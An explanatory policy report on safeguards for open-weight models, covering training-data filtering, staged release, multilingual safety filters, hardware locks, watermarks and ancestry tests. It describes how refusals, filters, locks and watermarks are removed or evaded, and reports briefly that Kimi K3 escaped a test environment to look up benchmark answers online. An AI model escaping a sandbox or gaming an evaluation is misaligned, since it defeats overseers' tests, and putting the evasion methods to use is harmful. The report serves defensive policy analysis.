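Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap can widen even while filtered models improve. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and left out the proteins of viruses. They scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Between 8 million and 3 billion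 weights, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered one's by 0.071, so the filtered model still got better at the task that the filter was meant to suppress.

Fine-tuning on the removed viral protein sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 in H100 time, even for the largest model. Fine-tuning took three to six times as much computation at 3 billion weights as at 650 million, so the cost might become a serious obstacle for far larger models. But the sequences were easy to find, since most viral sequences are in public databases. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that a filter protects best when the missing material is hard to obtain.

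### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published a rare measurement of how removing dangerous training material affects a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the model in the autumn of 2026, the company removed cyberattack material from part of its training and published scores with and without the removal. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it more, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and security tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

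The company's in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run any code it liked on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
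| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Training had raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and the removal lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still write working exploits for most of these flaws. K3 was already capable of some harm before this training. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

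Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because it draws on so much ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, a model must read unfamiliar code, follow what happens in the computer's memory, write a test, work out why it failed and try again. Training a model to repair software teaches it the same skills. A developer can keep most of biology while leaving out papers on making viruses more transmissible, but a coding model that never learned to debug would be useless.

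Moonshot's test only partly tests data filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer that filtered from the start might get a larger reduction. Roland and colleagues filtered cybersecurity papers from the start in a model with 800 million weights, and this suppressed the subject well. However, they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, which is a very different task from breaking into a computer.

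### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked each one twice, with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. An attacker who connects a model to a search engine, or pastes in a scientific paper, therefore gets around the filter without training the model.

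Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupted the model's use of the passage as well as its memory. But none of the defences held when the team fine-tuned the models before giving them the passages.

The experiment does not show that a filtered model with a library is as dangerous as an unfiltered one. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so they tested reading more than scientific judgement. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves, which limits what the model adds. This argument is weaker for a strong model, which could combine 50 papers and explain them to someone who could not understand them without help. Web browsing was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered gpt-oss improved in biology.

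### What recipients lose

The keyword list in Deep Ignorance included ordinary terms such as "pathogen", and the strictest filter dropped any document that contained enough of the listed terms. It could easily have removed guidance on a cholera outbreak. Where the team also used a classifier to check flagged documents, it kept nearly half of them, but errors are still likely. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

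Better classifiers would not remove the whole conflict, because some of the knowledge has both harmful and beneficial uses. WMDP-Bio has questions on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells. Several vaccines against Covid-19 and Ebola use them. A filter that makes a model fail those questions also makes it less useful to a country that wants to produce its own vaccines.

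This loss has been measured in protein models. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered model, which has 3 billion weights, did worse at ranking mutations in viral proteins by an average of 0.124, and by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV. It also appeared to do worse for the family that includes dengue, but with only three tests the difference could be chance. Laboratories that track viral evolution need this ability. The developers of two published biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left viral data out of their training.

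A filtered model may also give false answers instead of declining to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Further training can teach such a model to decline questions on the missing subject, but the type of filter affects how well this works. The model trained with medical words hidden learned to decline health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Neither model would suit a clinic, because the experiment removed medicine itself, but a developer filtering a narrower subject faces the same choice between filters.

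Honest users can restore some of the knowledge that filtering removes, with the same methods that attackers would use. A public-health laboratory could give a filtered model a collection of papers to consult offline, or retrain a protein model on the missing viral sequences. Both require staff with the right skills, and many of the institutions that open weights are supposed to help have none to spare.

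Roland and colleagues propose a way for developers to withhold a model's knowledge of a subject without discarding it. They add a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. Virology papers, for example, always train the virology module and only sometimes the shared weights, so deleting the module leaves a model much like one that was never trained on those papers. The developer could publish that version and offer the complete one to vetted laboratories, without training a second model. But if a laboratory received the module as a file, any leaked copy would be as hard to recall as published weights.

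Filtering has so far removed little cybersecurity skill from open models, so recipients have not lost much. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that seldom gets a security review. A bank in Nairobi that runs such software would want a model that can find flaws and confirm them, and confirming a flaw often means writing an exploit for it. If a future filter removed that skill, both the bank and criminals would lose it, while companies that could afford a closed model might still get it through hosted access.

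Filtering is harder for countries that train their own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on shared filters for weapons-related content, which would spare each developer from building its own. A model trained largely on Hausa or Amharic would need filters that recognise dangerous material in those languages, because an English keyword list would miss most of it.

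## Releasing a model in stages

A developer has to filter training data before training a model, and make the weights resistant to tampering before anyone else has a copy. It can also release the model in stages, widening access at each stage and checking the model beforehand, so that it can find problems while it still holds the only copy of the weights.

### From hosted chat to published weights

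A developer can stop at several points between keeping a model to itself and publishing it:

| Form of access | What recipients can do | What the developer can still see | What it can still change or withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted chat | Ask questions and read answers | Every conversation | The model, its filters and each account |
| API | Build the model into their own software | Every request and answer, but not what the software does with them | The same |
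| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own examples and use the result | Training examples, requests and answers | The same, plus the adapted model |
| Access for vetted researchers | Study the weights and try to remove safeguards | Who has access, and what they run if the work stays on its machines | Access, unless a researcher holds a copy |
| Split deployment | Run and alter some of the layers | The numbers that pass between the two parts | Its own layers, without which the model does not work |
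| Full release | Anything their hardware allows | Only what users choose to report | Future versions |

Hosted fine-tuning is the closest stage to open weights in which the developer still keeps the model. The American company Thinking Machines sells it through Tinker, a service that lets customers use their own data and write their own training procedure. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that hosted fine-tuning keeps most of the benefits of openness, but concedes that it allows more misuse than an ordinary API. A university could use such a service to improve a model's Hausa without renting a processor, but would lose the adapted model if the provider closed its account. Thinking Machines also has a financial interest in recommending this stage, because it sells the service.

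Researchers who can read and change the weights find things that chat users cannot. For example, Arditi and colleagues located the refusal mechanism because they could study open weights. A developer can offer this access on its own machines or, at greater risk, let approved researchers download a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

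Split deployment is the least familiar option. A language model's layers run in a fixed order, so the recipient can download some of them while the developer keeps the rest. For each token, the recipient's computer runs its own layers, sends the resulting numbers to the developer's server and waits for the server to run the others. If each round trip takes a fifth of a second, this adds 50 seconds of network delay to a 250-token answer. An ordinary hosted model needs only about one round trip for the whole answer.

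The developer can withdraw a split model by switching off its server, unless someone has already rebuilt the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and that nobody knows how much harder this gets as the model or the hidden share grows. Withholding more layers is presumably safer but leaves the recipient less to adapt. Casper and colleagues also consider publishing an encrypted model, so that users need the developer's help with every request. Existing tools for this handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than even a small language model has today.

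### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) recounts. It published the smallest version at once and three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own model of the same size in August. A developer gains little by holding a model back once someone else has released an equivalent.

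At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published a separate model file that it could not recall. Developers now usually widen access to a single model in stages, starting with hosted use that they can withdraw.

In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-wrote *Beyond Release*, described the options for releasing a model as a gradient. It ran from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights in between. The gradient mainly described a developer's choices and set no standard for how safe a model had to be before its developer moved to the next option.

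### Hosted first, weights later

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that it had postponed the release in July, citing safety concerns. It tested the model internally and then published the weights without a public hosted stage. In 2026 several developers opened access in two steps:

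| Model | First access | Weights published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted, July | About ten days later |
| Inkling-Small | Preview, mid-July | 30 July, about two weeks later |
| GLM-5.3 | Vetted security partners | Two weeks later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hosted, 23 October | 4 November, 12 days later |
| Inkling 2 Small | Hosted, 5 November | Planned for the following week |

On the day Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to release the full weights by 4 November, so the two-step launch was hardly a test. The company had cut the hacking material from the model's training before the launch, so its main safety decision did not depend on anything it learned in the 12 days between the two steps.

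Before Moonshot released the weights, customers could run public tests through the API, so Maier's observation that nobody outside the company could check its figures is slightly too strong. But customers could not remove the model's refusals and test it without them, which is the most important test for an open release.

A delay also has commercial uses. For 12 days Moonshot was the only company that could sell access to K3.1 Pro. Chipmakers and hosting companies can use the time to get ready, and by 5 November Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A delay between the hosted launch and the release of the weights is therefore poor evidence that anyone is checking for danger.

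Thinking Machines has published more about its checks. Before releasing Inkling, its first open-weight model, it ran its own safety tests, fine-tuned the model to look for worst-case abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It published the smaller version's weights on 30 July, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

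The second generation started on Tinker with closed weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. This plan is better than a fixed date with no outside tests, but a company that announces the week of release before the testers have finished clearly expects good results, and it would be embarrassing to retract the announcement.

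### Release by tiers of evidence

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers demonstrate a model's safety before each step toward greater openness. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was clearly useful to science, its developer could let credentialed researchers download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement made a model safe enough, it would not be released.

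The download tier is based on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved researchers under security rules. The comparison is useful for deciding whom to trust but less useful for containing a leak, because a stolen health record harms the people it describes, whereas anyone who obtains a stolen model can run it. Legal terms offer little extra protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military purposes even though its licence forbade this.

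They want developers to test models against specific threat scenarios, such as someone trying to make a chemical weapon. The results would go into a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to evidence. A developer might claim that a copy with its safeguards removed gives a novice no more help with a pathogen than a search engine does, and attach the results of trials in which novices tried both. Critics could then dispute the claim, the trials, or whether the trials support the claim.

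National AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Specialists in chemistry, biology and infrastructure would advise them, as a scientific advisory board advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Governments could also pair the institutes with security agencies, which have classified information about real threats. Formal international standards would be better, but Özcan and colleagues think they take too long to write.

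The proposal sets no numerical thresholds and gives no institute the power to stop a release. This matters because, as its own survey shows, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something similar after minimal tests. Özcan and colleagues also concede that the institutes have different priorities and that the American institute's future was uncertain. They describe TAR as promising, but *TamperBench* has since found that it offers little protection.

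Thinking Machines' framework has a similar gap. It tells developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and stresses that the steps need not end in open weights. But it does not yet specify what evidence justifies a step or which results should stop one. The company promises to specify both in a fuller version.

The best models might never reach the open tier under any strict tier system. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave most of the world without access to them. Developers could reduce the loss for poorer countries by offering cheap hosted access to these models, but those countries would again depend on foreign providers.

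### What a hosted stage can reveal

Releasing a model in stages is useful only if someone looks for problems and can still stop the release. While the model is hosted, users can discover through normal use that it gives bad medical advice in Swahili or refuses ordinary questions. Hosted use reveals much less about what happens after someone removes the safeguards, because the refusals and filters are still in place.

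Hosted fine-tuning narrows this gap. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it as a release stage would normally leave customers' training examples unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise theirs. But a criminal who knows that the weights will be out in 12 days has good reason to wait, because nobody will be monitoring use after that. Little misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weak evidence that people will not misuse the model later. The developer learns more by attacking its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

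Short stages also miss faults that take time to find. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. This had not become public in the ten days between the model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights.

Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to telling a software company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before it becomes public. Anthropic similarly gave Claude Mythos Preview first to a small group of trusted organisations. With an open-weight model, defenders may get more warning from closed models that reached the same ability earlier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skill, according to Hedlin. Two more weeks is short by comparison, although defenders do need to know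 what the particular model can do.

The final step, publishing the weights, calls for stronger evidence than the earlier ones because it can't be reversed. A developer can reverse a hosted launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that waits too long to publish the weights can still do so later. This favours waiting when a test result is unclear and another month could settle it, but not waiting indefinitely, because people go without the model's benefits in the meantime.

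Hosted stages also leave out people without a reliable connection, who are among those with the most to gain from a downloaded model. A rural clinic might run a version compressed to four bits per weight on an old laptop. Compression can change a model's behavior, and Casper and colleagues list it among the modifications that can impair safety. Testing the uncompressed model on a server would not reveal faults that appear only in the compressed version.

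### Who gets early access

Developers tend to give early access to organisations they already know. All four outside testers of Inkling are based in the United States or Britain. This is understandable, because a tester may see dangerous answers and needs enough staff to work quickly and the discipline to keep secrets. But it also keeps newcomers from building the track record they would need to qualify.

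The Brookings essay on African AI safety research reports that Sienka Dounia met with scepticism when requesting models, which fits this pattern. This is one researcher's account, from a January 2025 interview, and the essay does not say which developers were sceptical or why. The essay also names money and strict visa rules as reasons African researchers miss out on the networks where safety researchers exchange knowledge. A developer looking for testers would probably ask in those networks first.

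Excluding such researchers affects their careers and the quality of the tests. Developers test mostly in English, so they can miss harmful answers in Hausa. The Brookings essay proposes teams of African evaluators who specialise in local languages and follow shared standards.

Developers can offer early hosted access cheaply. A team in Kano needs only an account and a connection to test a hosted model, but would need processors to test a downloaded one. Developers could publish their criteria for choosing testers, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for refusals. They could also pay for the work, because a university with few researchers cannot easily spare them to check a company's product.

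### A staged release with evaluators in Nairobi and Jakarta

Imagine a developer with a model of 12 billion weights, meant for health advice in English, Swahili and Indonesian. It hires one team of evaluators in Nairobi and another in Jakarta. Before testing starts, they sign an agreement that fixes the tests and the results that would stop the release. The thresholds below are invented for illustration:

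| Step | Who has access | Test | Result that stops the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The developer, with both teams checking its results | Remove the refusals, train the model to be as dangerous as possible and test it on biology and hacking | It scores over five points above the best open-weight model, or reaches a danger level fixed in advance |
| 2 | Both teams, through an API, for four weeks | 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in each language | It complies with over 5% of the harmful requests or refuses over 10% of the harmless ones, in any language |
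| 3 | Both teams, through hosted fine-tuning, for four weeks | Fine-tune on harmless local health questions, then repeat step 2 | The same limits as in step 2 |
| 4 | Twenty clinics, on locked laptops with no internet, for eight weeks | Clinicians review 3,000 answers from the compressed version | Any answer could seriously injure a patient |
| 5 | The public, through a monitored API, for eight weeks | Review complaints and a sample of conversations | A serious new harm appears that retraining has not fixed |
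| 6 | Everyone, with the weights | None | None |

Suppose in step 2 the model complies with 12 of the 300 harmful requests in English and 9 in Swahili, or 4% and 3%. The Nairobi team then fine-tunes it on Swahili questions about malaria and childbirth. In English it still complies with 12 requests, but in Swahili the number rises to 36, or 12%. The release stops, although it would have continued if the model had been tested only in English. With 300 requests, a result near 5% could be off by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A score of 6% would therefore need to be checked with more requests, but 12% is clearly over the limit.

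Native speakers would read the answers and count garbled ones separately from refusals. The developer could then add Swahili refusals to the training data and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the new training made the model much more dangerous or capable, the developer would also have to repeat step 1.

Step 4 needs far more answers than step 2 because it looks for a rarer failure. If 1% of a model's answers were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 300:

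0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A sample of 300 answers with no dangerous ones can rule out rates above about 1%, and a sample of 3,000 can rule out rates above about 0.1%. For a national helpline with 10,000 questions a day, those limits equal 100 and ten dangerous answers a day. Allowing no dangerous answers is a strict rule, because a model that gave one in 10,000 would still fail the 3,000-answer test about a quarter of the time, and many doctors might fail it too. The teams could allow one or two failures if they reviewed more answers.

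Only step 1 tests what an attacker could do, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals that steps 2 and 3 measure. Those later steps protect honest users. Doing step 1 first limits the damage if someone copies the model from a clinic's laptop, since the leak would only mean the early release of a model that had already passed that test.

The agreement has to give the evaluators some power. The developer should pay them the same whatever they find and let them publish their results, with dangerous details removed. If a result crosses a limit, the model should stay at its current step until a repaired version passes. A safety institute could settle disputes, and Kenya is a founding member of the international network of such institutes. A private agreement binds only the developer that signs it, however.

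Steps 2 to 5 would take 24 weeks, or 16 if the clinics and the public API ran at the same time. Moonshot took 12 days. In those extra months a competitor might publish an equally capable model with no Swahili tests, and the developer would be under pressure to skip the remaining steps. The clinics could meanwhile use an older model, or the hosted version if they had an internet connection.

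## Which safeguards can travel with a transferred model

Evaluators can stop a release only while the developer still holds the weights. After that, users depend on the protection that comes with the file and whatever they build around it. Suppose a West African health ministry downloads a model with 12 billion weights, adapts it to Hausa and installs it in 200 clinics that have no internet. For each safeguard, the ministry would want to know four things:

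1. Does it work on every copy of the model?
2. Does it still work after honest fine-tuning?
3. Does it withstand someone who is trying to remove it?
4. Does it work offline?

| Safeguard | Copying | Honest fine-tuning | Deliberate tampering | Offline use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals in the weights | Yes | Often weaker | No | Yes |
| Bundled filter | Only if copied too | Yes, but it may fail in the new language | No, users can leave it off | Yes, if the computer has room |
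| Licence terms | Yes, on paper | Yes | No | Yes, but breaches are hard to notice |
| Hardware lock | Yes, copies fail on other machines | Only if someone locks the new version | Slows some attackers | Yes |
| Watermark in the weights | Yes | Partly | Weakens | The mark works, but checking it needs the developer |
| Ancestry test | Yes | Usually | Uncertain | Only if a tester can examine the model |
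| Platform rules | Only for copies on the platform | Same | No | No |
| Local institutions | No, they stay with the ministry | Yes, if they test again | No | Yes |

### Refusals and bundled filters

A model's refusals are stored in its weights, so every copy includes them. Further training in Hausa may weaken them, though merging the retrained model with the original assistant, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa, may restore some. An attacker can remove the refusals by training the model on a few dozen examples, and tamper-resistant training has done little to prevent this. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is a more durable safeguard.

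A filter supplied with the weights does not change when someone fine-tunes the main model, and it can run on the same offline computer if there is enough memory. The Hausa model needs about 14 of the 16 gigabytes on a gaming card. A filter with 8 billion weights would take another 8 gigabytes even at eight bits per weight, so each clinic would need a second card or a much smaller filter.

### How filters perform in local languages

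*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the makers of the filters PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard report coverage of 17 and 119 languages respectively, but that much of the non-English training data is machine-translated English. However, in *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 84 out of 100 on one multilingual test and 52 on a harder one. These are F1 scores, the usual measure, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

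*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on texts in seven Southeast Asian languages that native speakers had written or checked. Scores were only five or six points lower on average than in English. They fell by about 36 points on requests that required knowledge of local norms and taboos, and the fall was just as large when the requests were in English, so translation alone would not fix it. Local people also disagree about some of these cases, as Thai annotators did about whether criticism of the royal family was safe.

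For the ministry, the most relevant test is by Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*. They started from questions by 155 African experts, including health workers, and used language models to write rules and conversations that either followed or broke them. The table gives each filter's F1 score in English and its average across ten African languages, including Hausa:

| Filter | Weights | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
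| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 8 billion | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 8 billion | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

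Roughly half the conversations broke the rules, so a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67. Only two of the eight filters clearly beat that when both the rules and the conversations were in the African language. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with English rules, so a ministry using one could write its rules in English and apply them to Hausa conversations. Poor translation may partly explain the weaker results in the African language. The team discarded about 40% of its Hausa test cases because the translated rules or conversations were not good enough.

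Azime and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their test of ten African languages. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less at separating safe requests from unsafe ones, where random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard mostly missed harmful requests, while many other filters blocked harmless ones. Hosted models generally did much better, but an offline clinic cannot use them. The best downloadable model, a general-purpose Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%. It has 9 billion weights, so it too would need its own graphics card.

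The team also trained a filter with 270 million weights, which takes up about half a gigabyte and would fit beside the Hausa model. The team describes its small filters as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but this is a weak test because ShieldGemma, a Google filter about 30 times larger, averaged 53.1%. The small filter's training and test requests also came from the same language model, so patients' real messages may be harder to classify. Training on local data can still work well. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 88 for a filter trained with LoRA on data for Indian languages, with little gap between those languages and English.

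The ministry could improve a weak filter by changing the threshold at which it blocks text. Most filters estimate the probability that a text is harmful and block it above 50%. Tasawong and colleagues found that two common filters performed best with a threshold of about 10%. A few hundred labelled Hausa questions would be enough to choose a threshold and count how many patients the filter would wrongly turn away.

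A larger problem for clinics is a dangerous answer to an innocent question, such as the wrong dose of a malaria drug for a child. The small filter checks only requests, so it would miss such an answer. Llama Guard 3 checks answers, but in the Southeast Asian tests it misjudged more than 99% of cases where a safe request received a harmful answer. Clinicians still have to review what the model tells patients, even if a filter scores well.

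### What a licence can do

A licence applies to every copy, including adapted and offline ones. It is useful to the ministry, whose lawyers can check what it permits. But standard permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT do not prohibit harmful uses, so a developer who wants to forbid those uses has to add terms. To enforce those terms, the developer has to learn of the misuse, identify the user, show that the user's model came from its own, and find a court with jurisdiction over the user.

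Meta's experience with Llama shows how hard it is to enforce limits on use once a model's weights are released. The company called Chinese military research with Llama unauthorised but could not take the copies back. After the first Llama leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright notices to get a download tool removed from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The notices targeted copying rather than harmful use, and the weights continued to circulate on file-sharing networks.

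### How hardware locks work

A hardware lock makes a model run properly only on chosen machines. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues built two kinds in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024).

A soft lock lets the model run on other chips, but slowly or inaccurately. The developer trains the model to work well in a number format or at a level of compression that the approved chip handles efficiently, and to fail in the form that other chips would use. One locked image classifier scored 93% in the approved form and 10%, no better than guessing, in the other. An attacker can imitate the approved chip in software, though doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Retraining can also remove the lock. In some tests, five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy.

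A hard lock encrypts the weights, with a physical property of the approved machine as the key:

1. The developer measures something about the machine, such as how many clock cycles its graphics card takes to add a series of numbers.
2. A program turns the measurement into a key and encrypts the weights.
3. Each time the model starts, the machine measures itself again and decrypts the weights in memory.

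The clock measurement is a weak key because it has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Trying one value on the small test model took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the method, so an attacker with 100 processors could try them all in less than eight hours. Each guess would take longer on a larger model, but cards of the same make and model tend to give the same measurement, so a thief could buy a matching card instead. A better key comes from the pattern in a chip's memory when it powers up, which can be unique to one device and has too many possible values to guess. If that device breaks, however, the clinic's copy stops working and someone has to make a new one.

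These locks are at an early stage. Clifford and colleagues tested them on image classifiers and small language models, and warned that none provides security on its own. They also assumed that the attacker did not have the approved machine, so their results do not apply to a thief who takes a clinic's whole computer. The locks add little computing overhead, but minor chip revisions and driver updates can cause problems.

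The hardware could be expensive. If the lock required an H100, equipping 200 clinics would cost $5 million at $25,000 per chip, compared with $300,000 for gaming cards at $1,500 each. Casper and colleagues warn that requiring specialised hardware may exclude developers with few resources, the people the transfer is meant to help.

A lock also conflicts with adaptation. To train the model on Hausa, the ministry needs the decrypted weights, and it could then copy them freely. If the developer did the training and delivered only locked machines, the ministry would lose much of the freedom that open weights provide. Locking a model is also pointless if anyone can download an unlocked copy. Locks suit a model the developer is unwilling to publish but might lend to chosen clinics. Clifford and colleagues point out that locks could allow offline use of models that nobody could otherwise use offline.

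### Watermarks in the weights

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers do not notice but a program can detect. Most watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, so anyone running a downloaded model can switch them off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead puts the watermark in the weights of the model's last layer.

That layer, U, turns the model's internal state, h, into a score for every word or word fragment. The developer publishes a slightly altered layer, U + ΔW, which gives:

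(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

ΔWh is a small bonus for certain words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into many lists of favoured words, and the meaning of the text so far determines which lists get the bonus. Similar words get the bonus in passages with similar meanings, so part of the pattern remains when someone rephrases a text.

To check a text of T words or fragments, the developer compares how likely each one is with the altered layer and with the original:

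score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_altered ÷ p_original)

A high score suggests that the text came from the watermarked model. The developer must keep the original layer private, because subtracting it from the published one would reveal ΔW. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. The ministry would also have to send suspicious texts to the developer for checking.

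Bakshi and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. At that setting, it caught nearly all the text from Llama-2-7B, and 91% after another model had paraphrased it. Compressing the model hardly affected detection. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, the detector still caught all the news-style text but only 70% of the answers to instructions, which are closer to what a clinic's model would write. Deliberate fine-tuning on up to 60 million tokens weakened the mark further.

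Even if a detector catches 70% of a model's text and wrongly flags only 1% of other text, most of its alarms can be false. If a regulator checked 100,000 health leaflets, 1,000 of them from the model, the detector would correctly flag 700 and wrongly flag 990.

Merging is another problem for the Hausa model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested earlier watermarks against compression, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that these common changes can make such watermarks undetectable. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a watermark that remained detectable after every kind of merging tested. But BYOL takes 60% of each weight from a Hausa expert that started from the base model. If the developer had watermarked only the assistant version, the merged model would keep 40% of the watermark's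 added bonus.

Few developers seem to use these tools. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model for safety purposes. A watermark does not prevent misuse by itself. It helps investigators find out where a text came from, but they still need to find the person who produced it.

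### Tests of a model's ancestry

An ancestry test compares two models to determine whether one descends from the other. This could help a developer prove that someone had broken its licence, or help a safety institute find every model built on a faulty base. Casper and colleagues report that comparing two models takes little computing power, but that tracing the ancestry of all the models on a platform would require millions of comparisons. Hugging Face has more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Comparing them all with one another would take about 21 million comparisons, while checking each against 50 well-known base models would take about 325,000.

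Existing tests have mostly dealt with models with a single parent. They work poorly on merged models, such as the ministry's, and on small models trained to imitate a larger one. An attacker can also disguise a model's origin. Most of these tests require access to the weights, so they are little use if the attacker keeps the model on a private computer.

An honest user can do a much simpler check with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the ministry can confirm that nobody altered the file in transit. It can then calculate a new hash for the Hausa version and use it to check each clinic's copy. This takes very little time or money, but it cannot show whether the original was safe.

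Researchers also hope to give developers a way to prove how they trained a model, for example that they excluded dangerous texts. Casper and colleagues say that such a proof currently takes far too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

### Rules on hosting platforms

A platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to log in, or warn them about a fault. But according to Casper and colleagues, platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many, and removal does not affect copies that people already have.

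If the ministry publishes the Hausa model openly on a platform, universities and clinics elsewhere can use it, but so can anyone who wants to write scams in fluent Hausa. The ministry could instead approve each download, but it would need staff to check applicants, and anyone it approved could pass the file on.

### Evaluators, incident reports and safety staff

Someone has to retest the model after the Hausa training, notice harm in the clinics and have the authority to switch the model off. Transferring the model does not provide these people, but they can protect patients with or without an internet connection.

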